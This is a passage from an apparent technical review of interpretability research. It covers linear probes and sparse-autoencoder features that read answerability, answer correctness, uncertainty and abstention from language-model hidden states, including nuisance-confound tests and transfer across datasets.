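Training on data in which target and nuisance were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect. On the restaurant reviews, some of it remained for Qwen, and individual scores still moved. The median absolute change was 0.25, even though the signed effect was only 0.07. Part of the reason is that the directions for service and food overlap. The best AUROC on these reviews was also lower, 0.924 instead of 0.966, but the higher figure comes from test data in which the opinion about the food usually predicts the opinion about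 the service, so the drop is not purely a loss.

### Projecting out the nuisance and choosing by conflict

A researcher who cannot balance the data has two other remedies, both of which need nuisance labels but no edited texts.

The first is to remove the nuisance's direction from the hidden states before training the probe. Klein estimates the direction separately within each target class, as the difference between the average states with and without the nuisance:

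$$d_t = \text{mean}(h\mid T=t,N=1)-\text{mean}(h\mid T=t,N=0)$$

Comparing all texts with $N=1$ to all texts with $N=0$ would not work, because at 90% agreement that difference also contains most of the target. To project out a single direction $d$, one subtracts from each state the part that lies along it:

$$h' = h-\frac{h\cdot d}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

If $h=(3,1)$ and $d=(1,1)$, then $h\cdot d=4$ and $d\cdot d=2$, so $h'=(3,1)-\frac{4}{2}(1,1)=(1,-1)$. Since $h'$ is perpendicular to $d$, a probe trained on states edited this way can no longer use that direction. To remove both $d_0$ and $d_1$, let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as $d_0$ and $d_1$. Then $h'=h-QQ^{\top}h$.

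Klein compared logistic probes with and without this projection. On the biographies, the two were equally accurate for Qwen, but the projection reduced sensitivity to gender from 0.22 to 0.07. Some sensitivity can remain because the projection removes only the average difference between two groups of training texts, and an edit to a particular text can also move its state in other directions.

The second remedy is to change how the researcher selects among trained probes. Instead of the probe with the highest AUROC on the development data, they choose the one with the highest conflict score. Klein tested this at 90% agreement, first with the standard probes alone and then with the projected ones added. The table gives the sensitivity of the selected probe for Qwen and then for Gemma:

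| Target and nuisance | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict score | By conflict score, projected probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment, negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Selection alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. When projected probes were included, the average drop was at most 0.007, and selecting by conflict score led to a projected probe every time. Choosing the probe with the lowest leakage among the near-best probes was less reliable and increased sensitivity to negation.

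The loss in AUROC was larger in a fifth setting, which Klein reports only as a supplement. There the target is whether an online comment is toxic, and the nuisance is whether it mentions Muslims or LGBTQ people. Combining the two remedies reduced the sensitivity from 0.43 to 0.15 for Qwen and from 0.31 to 0.11 for Gemma, but AUROC fell by about 0.035 because the probes gave up a feature that does predict the label in data from the same source. The judges rejected most of the edits, because replacing one group with another often changed what the comment claimed.

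### Requirements for a test on answerability

The sizes of these effects do not carry over to answerability, but the procedure does. The researcher would first name a nuisance, such as negation in the question, and collect all four combinations: answerable and unanswerable questions, each with and without a negation. They would then train probes at several levels of agreement and apply edits like these to the passage about the whaling treaty:

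| Edit | Change | Effect on a score that reads answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The passage no longer mentions which whales the treaty protected; the question asks which ones | Rises |
| Target, reversed | The passage now gives the treaty's name; the question asks for the name | Falls |
| Nuisance | "Which whales did the 1937 treaty protect?" becomes "Which whales did the 1937 treaty not allow people to hunt?" | None |
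| Placebo | A synonym replaces a neutral word in another sentence | None |

The first two edits leave the question unchanged, so its wording cannot explain a change in the score. Du and Hu's SQuAD pairs hold the passage constant instead. A dataset that groups two passages with two questions, where each passage answers a different question, would control for both. The label would depend on the pairing, so a classifier that saw only the passage or only the question would perform at chance. Word overlap could still predict the label, so the passage that lacks the answer should mention the same people, places and dates as the one that contains it.

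After each target edit, the researcher needs to check the whole passage, since another sentence may still give the answer. Invented documents such as those in RepLiQA would be safer than Wikipedia articles, because a model might have learned in training which whales the real treaty protected. The researcher could train the probe on questions made unanswerable in some ways and test it on questions made unanswerable in another, as Goel and colleagues did. They could also repeat the measurement with several instructions, as Noël did.

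Checking the edits would also take more human work than it did for Klein. Language models can usually tell whether a review is positive. But they often answer questions that a passage does not answer, so a model checking the edits may wrongly judge that a question is still answerable.

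## Probes tested on datasets they were not trained on

Edited questions take a lot of work to make, and each kind of edit tests only one nuisance. An easier test uses existing datasets. Researchers train a probe on one, freeze it, and score it on another. The crowdworkers behind SQuAD 2.0 wrote impossible questions on purpose and tended to use words such as "never", while the question writers for RepLiQA had no such aim. A probe that detects "never" should do well on SQuAD 2.0 and badly on RepLiQA.

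This works only if the second dataset lacks the cue. Suppose again that hidden states contain the target $T$ along a direction $u$ and a nuisance $N$ along a perpendicular direction $v$. Add a constant vector $m_d$ for whatever all inputs in dataset $d$ have in common, such as their format:

$$h = T\,u + N\,v + m_d + \varepsilon$$

If $N$ agrees with $T$ in 90% of the training examples, the difference of means is $u + 0.8v$. On a new dataset where they agree in a share $r'$ of examples, the average scores of the two classes differ by

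$$1 + 0.8\,(2r'-1)$$

The gap is 1.64 if the new dataset has the same confound ($r'=0.9$), 1 if it has none ($r'=0.5$) and 0.36 if the correlation is reversed ($r'=0.1$). The probe transfers without loss when both datasets have the same confound, but even a probe that reads only $N$ would have an AUROC of 0.9 on both.

SelfAware and KUQ both collect questions that nobody can answer, and both take their answerable questions from quiz-style datasets. Kamiński and colleagues found that a classifier based only on weighted word counts, trained on either dataset, reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe that transfers between the two may therefore be recognising quiz questions.

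Failure to transfer is also ambiguous. The vector $m_d$ adds the same amount to every score in a dataset, which leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push all the scores to one side of the threshold. Accuracy on balanced data then falls to 50%, even though the probe still ranks the questions correctly. The new questions may also be unanswerable for a different reason. If a model represents a missing sentence and an unsolved scientific problem along different directions, a probe for missing sentences will fail to detect the unsolved problem even if it reads no nuisance.

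### The first transfer test

In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues trained separate probes on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue and tested each on the other two datasets. F1 fell but stayed well above that of probes on the embedding layer. They concluded that the probes largely identify abstract answerability rather than shallow features of one dataset.

This baseline is too weak to support the conclusion, because it picks up little or no information about answerability. Slobodkin and colleagues also made questions unanswerable in the same way for Natural Questions and MuSiQue, by swapping in the paragraph closest in meaning, so a probe that detects a poorly fitting paragraph could transfer between these two datasets. Transfer to or from SQuAD 2.0 is better evidence, because its unanswerable questions refer to their accompanying paragraphs.

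### Five kinds of answerability and sparse autoencoders

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used test sets that differ much more from one another. They trained linear probes on 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 examples, half of them unanswerable, using the last token's state at layers 20 and 31 of Google's chat model Gemma 2. They repeated this with ten random training samples.

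They compared the probes with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary from ordinary text, without labels, by trying to reconstruct the states accurately while using few vectors for each. Each dictionary entry is called a feature, and the autoencoders in this study have about 131,000. For feature $j$, the autoencoder computes

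$$a_j = w_j\cdot h + b_j$$

and sets the result to zero if it is below a threshold. Heindrich and colleagues mainly use $a_j$ before this last step. A probe on one feature is then an ordinary linear probe whose direction must come from the dictionary. They use the SQuAD labels only to choose the feature and to fit a scale and a constant. Since SQuAD had no special role in building the dictionary, one might hope that its features depend less on cues peculiar to SQuAD.

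The five datasets define answerability in quite different ways:

| Dataset | Answerable example | Unanswerable example |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage contains the answer | The passage is on the topic but lacks the answer |
| IDK | "Singapore has reported 16 deaths." Where are the deaths? | "Showed the arrest of the prime suspect." Where was the arrest? |
| BoolQ | A yes/no question that the passage settles | A yes/no question with the passage of a similar question |
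| Equations | n = 53, v = 90; what is n / v? | n = 17, u = 38; what is n × t? |
| Celebrities | A text praises the actor Gerard Butler; how old is he? | The same text praises "Tania Scott", a randomly generated name |

At layer 31, the probes reached an accuracy of about 0.9 on new SQuAD questions, and the best features reached about 0.8. The accuracy of both varied widely on other datasets. The probes and several features did well on the equation dataset, and a few features matched the probes on IDK. The probes did badly on the celebrity dataset, where some features did better, and the features did badly on BoolQ. Results were generally worse at layer 20, even on the equation dataset. Training on BoolQ instead of SQuAD lowered most scores considerably, perhaps because BoolQ's unanswerable questions were all made in the same way.

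Not all of these failures count against the probe. Neither celebrity text gives the actor's age, so both questions are unanswerable by SQuAD's definition. A probe that detects whether the passage contains the answer should score them alike, but that would count as a failure in this test. The high scores on the equations are not clear evidence for the probe, because the question in the unanswerable version is always about a letter that has not appeared before. A probe could detect the new letter without representing that the problem can't be solved.

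Probes from different training samples had similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity, yet their accuracy on the other datasets varied strongly. A small difference in direction can have a large effect on unfamiliar data. Two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.98 differ by about 0.2 along some perpendicular direction. The two probes will classify SQuAD questions almost identically if SQuAD states hardly vary in that direction. But if another dataset's states lie 10 units away from the SQuAD states along it, the probes' scores there differ by 2, which could easily exceed the gap between the classes. Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy with the threshold from SQuAD, so their results don't show whether accuracy fell because the scores shifted like this or because the probes ranked answerable and unanswerable questions less well. Five rewordings of the SQuAD prompt made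 little difference, so the probes were not simply tied to one phrasing of the instruction.

Heindrich and colleagues found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each dataset when they searched with that dataset's own labels. These features differed from those they found using SQuAD. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD, but did no better than the best single feature on the other datasets. They suspect that the autoencoder has split a complex concept into several narrow features. Alternatively, the model may have no single representation of answerability and may represent each kind of gap separately.

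### Transfer between passages and the shifted threshold

Lavi and colleagues separated a loss of ranking from a shifted threshold, using SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Their probe is the difference of means that, when added to the model's states, most encourages the reply "unanswerable". They measure this effect on $K$ validation examples with the score

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\log p_i - \log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

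where $p_i$ is the probability that the reply to example $i$ starts with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". If the probability for one example rises from 0.1 to 0.9, its term rises from −2.2 to 2.2.

Lavi and colleagues compared this direction with a logistic classifier modelled on that of Slobodkin and colleagues. Within a dataset, the classifier detected slightly more of the unanswerable questions (87.0% on Llama and 86.4% on Gemma) than the direction did (83.6% and 81.9%). On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2 percentage points and the direction's by 7.4.

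Recall on unanswerable questions can be misleading, because a probe that flags every question has a recall of 100%. The SQuAD direction on Llama flagged 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but also 83.6% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction flagged almost no answerable questions on SQuAD, but it caught only 18.5% of the unanswerable ones.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which accounts for both kinds of error, for Llama, in percent. Where a cell has two numbers, the first uses the threshold from the training dataset and the second uses a new threshold fitted on 800 labelled examples from the test dataset. The direction is the same for both.

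| Direction from | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83 | 92, 91 | 76, 77 | 57, 77 |
| RepLiQA | 81, 81 | 96 | 76, 78 | 59, 75 |
| Natural Questions | 81, 80 | 91, 91 | 79 | 62, 63 |
| MuSiQue | 59, 83 | 68, 91 | 62, 77 | 77 |

With new thresholds, the score depends mostly on the test dataset and very little on the direction's source. The MuSiQue direction separates SQuAD questions about as well as SQuAD's own direction does, so its low score with the old threshold came from a shift in the probe's outputs rather than poorer ranking. Across both models, the new thresholds improved transfer by 2.7 to 23.7 points, depending on the test dataset, which left the transferred directions an average of 2.6 points below directions derived from the test dataset.

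After recalibration, the Natural Questions direction still flags 71% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue, which is hard to explain. The threshold rule picks the cut that comes closest to catching every unanswerable question with no false alarms. By that measure, this cut is no better than flagging half the questions at random, so the recalibration may have gone wrong here.

The direction transferred better than the classifier to SQuAD, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, scoring 1.8 to 11.9 points higher in macro F1 with the original thresholds. On MuSiQue, the classifier scored 8.4 to 12.2 points higher. A permutation test found the direction significantly more accurate in 7 of the 12 train-test combinations on each model. With new thresholds for the direction, this rose to 11 on Llama and 10 on Gemma, but the comparison is uneven because the classifier apparently kept its old threshold. The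 two methods may also use different layers, since Slobodkin and colleagues took their states from the last layer. The results therefore don't show that a difference of means generally transfers better than logistic regression.

### Errors that came from the labels

Lavi and colleagues also examined 100 of the direction's errors by hand, half from SQuAD and half from Natural Questions, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. In another 12, the passage contained the answer but did not clearly connect it to the question. For instance, one passage lists the officers of the US House of Representatives who receive special office suites, and the question asks for the top five leadership positions. The remaining 9 examples had odd grammar or needed the article's title.

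Of the 26 wrong labels, 18 were in Natural Questions, where the swapped paragraph sometimes contains the answer. If this sample is representative, about 8% of the Natural Questions items have a wrong label, and correcting them could raise the score of the dataset's own direction from 79% to at most about 86%. Wrong labels would also help explain why every direction in the table, given a suitable threshold, scores between 77% and 79% on this dataset.

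Lavi and colleagues conclude that many errors come from ambiguous inputs and flawed data rather than clear failures of the method. But the direction was at fault in just over half of the errors they sampled, and in 20 of the 25 errors on questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. Because they sampled only errors, their analysis can't show how often the direction agreed with a wrong label.

### Questions without a passage

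Lavi and colleagues applied their four directions, which were learned from passages, to SelfAware and CREPE, a harder test because the questions come without passages. With the original thresholds, F1 was 46–57 on SelfAware and 36–46 on CREPE. New thresholds raised these scores to 71–79 and 59–62. If these are macro F1 scores, like most of their results, random guessing would give roughly 50, so transfer is substantial on SelfAware but weak on CREPE.

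The passage datasets don't contain SelfAware's contrast between quiz questions and speculation, so the directions were not trained to separate the two. They could still respond to the contrast, because directions for two distinct properties can overlap, as Klein's restaurant reviews showed. A direction for missing information may partly overlap with one for speculative questions.

Wagner trained a probe on SelfAware using Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.76 on simple factual questions about countries, where the answerable questions name prominent countries and the unanswerable ones name invented countries. A probe trained on the country questions reached 0.64 on SelfAware. The unanswerable questions in the two sets share neither genre nor vocabulary, so Wagner takes this transfer as evidence that the probes share a component that goes beyond wording. However, the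 model's confidence in its own answers separated real from invented countries with an AUROC of 0.90. The shared component could therefore be the model's unfamiliarity with the subject, which often accompanies unanswerability but is a different property.

The SelfAware probes also transferred to CREPE, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.70 across five models, slightly below that of logistic probes trained on CREPE. The transferred probes outperformed the word-count classifier, which had an AUROC of 0.59, but that classifier was trained on CREPE. A closer control would be one trained on SelfAware and tested on CREPE.

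### Missing information and unknowable answers

Kamiński and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with six open-weight models of 8 to 31 billion parameters and six datasets of about 600 questions each. They grouped the datasets by the reason a question can't be answered. SUM and UMWP contain mathematics problems, some of which lack a necessary quantity. SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue contain questions whose passages may lack the answer, and SelfAware and KUQ contain questions that nobody can answer. AUROC varied as follows across the models:

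| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset, averaged over datasets | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| SUM and UMWP, either direction | 0.77 to 0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, either direction | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, either direction | 0.38 to 0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, either direction | 0.17 to 0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46 to 0.57 |

Transfer was reliable only between datasets where questions are unanswerable for the same reason. Word choice is unlikely to explain the transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. This version of MuSiQue includes each question twice, once with sufficient paragraphs and once with a necessary paragraph replaced by a similar one, and a word-count classifier scored 0.48 on it. The same classifier scored only 0.24 on SUM, which also has closely matched versions of each problem, probably because the training data contains the matched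 version of a test problem with the opposite label.

An AUROC of 0.17 is as far from chance as 0.83, so the probe separates the classes well but in reverse, scoring answerable questions above unanswerable ones. It must be using something that correlates with unanswerability in one dataset and with answerability in the other.

Results between groups also depended on the layer. Kamiński and colleagues chose the layer with the best average score within datasets. With the first four datasets, the AUROC between mathematics and SQuAD ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ changed the chosen layer in three models, for example from 20 to 29 in Qwen3.5-9B, and the lower end of the range fell to 0.38.

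SelfAware probes have an AUROC of about 0.995 on SelfAware but are close to chance on SUM. To test whether wording caused the failure, Kamiński and colleagues predicted each hidden state from the weighted word counts of the question and subtracted the prediction:

$$h' = h - \hat h(\text{word counts})$$

Kamiński and colleagues fitted the prediction on training data only. New probes on the remainder $h'$ still reached 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware. Their transfer to SUM improved in all six models, rising from 0.51–0.55 to 0.77–0.80 in three but reaching only 0.53–0.63 in the other three. In the first three, the original probes had apparently relied so much on wording that they failed to use a component the two datasets share. They conclude that it is still unresolved whether models represent unknowable questions separately. Comparisons of the directions' angles were also inconclusive, because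 the apparent separation disappeared after rescaling to account for how the states vary.

Training on several domains at once did not solve the problem. For five of the models, probes trained on all but one domain scored 0.87 to 0.94 when the domain left out was questions with passages, 0.68 to 0.86 when it was unknowable questions, and 0.67 to 0.80 when it was mathematics. These figures are optimistic because they use whichever layer worked best on the domain left out.

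The probes' thresholds transferred worse than their rankings of questions. Kamiński and colleagues used such probes as a gate that makes the model abstain when the estimated probability that a question is unanswerable exceeds 0.5. On the two models they examined in detail, the gate blocked 94% to 99% of the mathematics problems and none of the SQuAD questions, although the probe usually ranked the questions within each dataset better than chance. Across four models, the gate increased the share of questions handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain increased it by a further 5 to 9 points.

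### Questions that become answerable during a conversation

Kamiński and colleagues also tested whether the probes can track answerability over a conversation. They wrote 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, Maria has made 6 trays of muffins. Later turns add that each tray holds 12 muffins, that she sells each muffin for $2, and that she first donates a quarter of them. The model can calculate that she will raise $108 only after it has all of these details. Each point in a conversation has a label for whether the user has given enough information to complete the task.

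On three of the four models tested, the frozen single-question probes had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers. Probes at the first one or two layers did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, but those layers are close to the surface text. The probes usually signalled one or two turns too early that the model had enough information.

Probes trained on the conversations reached 0.93, but so did a score based only on how far the conversation had progressed. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only states from the same turn, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 and a word-count classifier reached 0.79. The failed transfer therefore shows that the single-question probes don't pick up a signal available even from word counts, not that the model has a separate representation of missing information in conversations.

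### Predicting correct answers before the model replies

Probes for answer correctness show a similar pattern. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly from its state at the end of the question. They calculated the difference between the mean states for questions answered correctly and incorrectly on TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and tested it on five other datasets and six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

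As a text baseline, they trained a logistic classifier on question vectors from an OpenAI embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text without access to the model under test. The table shows the range of AUROC across the six models:

| Test dataset | Example | Hidden states | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Name the four holy books of the Hindu religion | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.85 |
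| Cities | Which country is Hungerford in? | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Notable people | When was Thabo Mbeki born? | 0.68 to 0.83 | 0.58 to 0.72 |
| Olympic medals | Who won team gymnastics in 1948? | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | What is 5 plus 2? | 0.78 to 0.86 | 0.34 to 0.53 |
| GSM8K | Word problems with several steps | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text baseline beat the probe for five of the six models, but on cities, notable people and simple arithmetic, the probe beat the baseline for every model. A text classifier can therefore match a probe within one dataset by using cues that don't carry over to others, so comparing the two on datasets they weren't trained on is more informative than comparing them within a dataset.

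The probe may still be reading a correlate of correctness, such as how familiar a name is. In the notable people dataset, the correct answers with the highest scores on one model were the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. A direction for name familiarity would rank these questions in much the same way, but would help little with GSM8K, whose problems are about invented people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues propose that factual recall and mathematical reasoning have separate correctness signals. The good results on simple arithmetic suggest that the difficulty with GSM8K lies in reasoning over several steps rather than in handling numbers.

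A direction trained on GSM8K classified 65% to 67% of its questions correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA direction, so GSM8K states do contain some usable information. Directions from the smaller datasets were mostly perpendicular to one another, except those for cities and notable people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of them capture cues specific to one dataset. Thresholds were again unreliable. On Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on the cities dataset but an accuracy of exactly 50%.

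### How much carries over

The size of the shared component depends on what one compares it with. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC corresponds to a distance $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On their first four datasets, Kamiński and colleagues' probes had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 when tested on the dataset they were trained on, and 0.72 to 0.83 when tested on the others. The separation $d$ fell from 2.2–2.9 to 0.8–1.4, so between a third and a half of it remained. When Wagner's probes trained on SelfAware were tested on CREPE, only about a fifth of the separation remained.

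But CREPE is difficult even for probes trained on it. On CREPE, the SelfAware probes achieve at least 70% of the separation of CREPE-trained probes with logistic regression, and 55% to 68% with the difference of means. Lavi and colleagues' recalibrated directions lose even less when moved between passage datasets. Much of the near-perfect score on SelfAware is therefore specific to that dataset, but a moderate part transfers, most reliably when both datasets have the same kind of unanswerable question.

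This component may be a correlate of answerability. Lavi and colleagues told the model to reply "unanswerable" where appropriate and chose the direction that most increased that reply, so their probe may transfer to other passages because it detects a coming refusal. Wagner used invented countries, so his probe may detect unfamiliarity. A probe that detects the model's expectation of failing could also transfer from trivia to cities and from passages to speculation, because that expectation tends to accompany the label in all these datasets.

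## Answerability, correctness and refusal measured on the same questions

A dataset with a single label cannot separate answerability from a model's expectation of failing. Researchers can separate the two by labelling the same questions for both properties and comparing groups that differ in only one. For answerability and correctness there are three groups, because nobody can answer an unanswerable question correctly. A probe's score should rank the groups differently depending on what it reads:

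| What the score reads | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | high | high | low |
| Whether the model will be right | high | low | low |
| Quiz question or speculation, on SelfAware | high | high | low |

The wrongly answered questions distinguish a probe for answerability from a probe for expected success, but not from a probe for genre, because answerability and genre predict the same ranking on SelfAware.

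### Output confidence and the answerability probe

Wagner compared these groups on his SelfAware samples. Each of the five chat models answered every question in a few words, and he recorded how confident the model was in its output. One measure was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, and the other was the entropy of the prediction for the first token, which is low when one token gets nearly all the probability. He then trained logistic classifiers on these two numbers and on the hidden states, using the same questions for both. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models:

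| Input to the classifier | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Confidence predicts whether an answer is right, but hardly predicts whether the question has an answer. The hidden states contain information about both. They predict correctness better than confidence does on the three largest models, but worse on the two smallest.

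The group averages for Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters show the same contrast. They are in standard deviations, and a high probe score here means "answerable":

| Group | Output confidence | Answerability probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

When confidence is plotted against the probe's score, right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions form an L with wrong answers at the corner. Confidence separates right from wrong answers by 1.00, but wrong answers from unanswerable questions by only 0.19, with a 95% interval that includes zero. The probe separates right from wrong answers by 0.04 and wrong answers from unanswerable questions by 1.76.

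The other models show the same pattern. The probe's gap between right and wrong answers is at most 7% of its gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions. A probe that mainly read the model's chance of success would have grouped wrong answers with unanswerable questions, so this explanation fails on SelfAware.

Genre remains a possible explanation, since the right and wrong answers are both to quiz questions. CREPE would be a better test because its classes come from the same forum, but Wagner has no correctness labels for it because its questions require long explanations that he could not check against a list of accepted answers.

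### Training without the wrong answers

The training labels may have produced part of this pattern. They put right and wrong answers in the same class, which discourages the probe from separating them. Wagner therefore trained new probes on correctly answered and unanswerable questions only, and then scored wrongly answered questions that the probes had not seen. The position of the wrong answers between the other two groups is

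$$\frac{\bar s_{\text{wrong}}-\bar s_{\text{unanswerable}}}{\bar s_{\text{right}}-\bar s_{\text{unanswerable}}}$$

where $\bar s$ is a group's average score. A value of 0 puts them level with the unanswerable questions and a value of 1 level with the correctly answered ones. The values in the first column below follow from the gaps that Wagner reports for the original probes.

| Model | Position, original probe | Position, wrong answers left out | AUROC for right against wrong, wrong answers left out |
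|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The wrong answers are still much closer to the correct ones than to the unanswerable questions, and the new probes separate them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. Wagner concludes that the grouping comes from the model's internal representation rather than the labels. That holds for the order of the groups, but the labels did make the original grouping look tighter. Without wrong answers in training, the gap between wrong and right answers is 15% to 29% of the distance between unanswerable and correctly answered questions, compared with at most 7% when wrong answers were included.

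Some residue is expected, because every answerable question in the reduced training set is one the model got right. Answerability and correctness therefore agree perfectly there, and the probe can use both. The residue is larger in the bigger models, whose states also predict correctness better. The smallest model's AUROC of 0.60 could be due to chance, since it is based on about 21 right and 54 wrong answers and has a margin of error of about 0.15 either way. The values near 0.70 are probably not due to chance. A researcher who trains an answerability probe using only the answerable questions that the model gets right, perhaps to get clean examples, would get a score that mixes answerability with correctness.

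Since confidence and the probe make different mistakes, a system can use both. Wagner's policy gives an answer only if each score clears its own threshold. He allowed the system to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and to give at most half of its potential wrong answers, and checked both limits on separate data. For Llama, the test set contained only 16 right answers. The policy kept 12 of them (75%), a threshold on confidence alone kept 5 (31%), and a classifier that combined both scores kept 13 (81%).

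### Uncertainty about a question and about an answer

Output confidence depends on the answer the model wrote. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this answer-level uncertainty, $U(x,y)$, from query-level uncertainty, $U(x)$, where $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. An algorithm estimates $U(x)$ before the model writes anything. The paper's estimate of $U(x)$, called internal confidence, needs no training.

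The paper on query-level uncertainty tests its estimate by whether the model goes on to answer correctly, not by whether the question is answerable. If the model fails, the question counts as outside its knowledge. A model that does not know who succeeded the first President of Namibia would therefore have that question grouped with the one about the fastest form of transportation in 2050, although only the second is unanswerable. An estimate made before the model answers can thus track either expected success, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes do, or answerability.

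Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for separate internal signals of uncertainty and error. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to the options:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\log p_i$$

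Entropy over the four answer options is 0 if one option gets all the probability and 1.39 if all four are equally likely. Patel and colleagues labelled the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and dropped the rest. For each feature of a sparse autoencoder, they compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers, which holds correctness fixed, and confident wrong answers with confident right answers, which holds confidence fixed. On Llama, 700 features were more active only when the model was uncertain, 255 only when it was wrong, and 102 in both cases.

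Next, Patel and colleagues set features to zero while the model ran. Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by up to 10.2 percentage points. Removing an error feature changed it by an average of 0.03 points. Removing 55 of the 102 features that respond to both uncertainty and error raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut entropy from 0.82 to 0.21.

Removing the 102 features made the model far more confident but only slightly more accurate, which shows that confidence can change without much change in correctness. The gain in accuracy does not show that the features are harmful as a group, because Patel and colleagues had kept only those whose individual removal lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. When they screened for lower entropy alone, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

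Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct internal phenomena, but their evidence for a separate correctness signal is weak. The error features predict correctness at close to chance, whereas three of the features that respond to both uncertainty and correctness reach an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of output entropy. Which features count as error features also depends on the threshold between confident and uncertain. With a single cut at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in that category, and most of the others moved to the group that responds to both. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests.

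A correctness probe on these models may therefore mainly detect uncertainty. Every MMLU question has a correct option, so the experiment does not test whether either signal is separate from answerability.

### Abstention on answerable and unanswerable questions

Abstention can occur with either kind of question, so all four combinations are available. In a small experiment from 2026, Llama 3.1 8B answered all 3,369 SelfAware questions, and a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-3B, judged whether each reply was an answer or an abstention. The scores below are projections onto the difference of means at layer 15, with high values for answerable questions:

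| Question | Reply | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Answer | 1,696 | 1.43 |
| Answerable | Abstention | 641 | 1.56 |
| Unanswerable | Abstention | 252 | −1.47 |
| Unanswerable | Answer | 780 | −1.82 |

Llama abstained on 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones. A probe that detected only whether the model was about to abstain would therefore predict answerability no better than chance (its AUROC would be 0.49). Logistic probes reached a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, so they must detect more than that. This is evidence against abstention as the explanation for Lavi and colleagues' results, although it comes from a different dataset and a different prompt.

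Probes for correct abstention reached only 74.1%. Llama may represent its decision to abstain less clearly than it represents answerability. Noisy labels could also explain the difference, because the check on Qwen's judgements covered only 15 replies. The decision may also form only after Llama has written part of its reply, so the state at the end of the prompt would not yet contain it. Kazei's probes for refusal were more accurate, but they were used on factual questions and a different model.

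Oddly, Llama was more likely to answer an unanswerable question when the probe scored it as more unanswerable. The unanswerable questions it answered scored 0.35 lower on average than those on which it abstained. This difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but it is only a ninth of the distance between the answerable and unanswerable classes.

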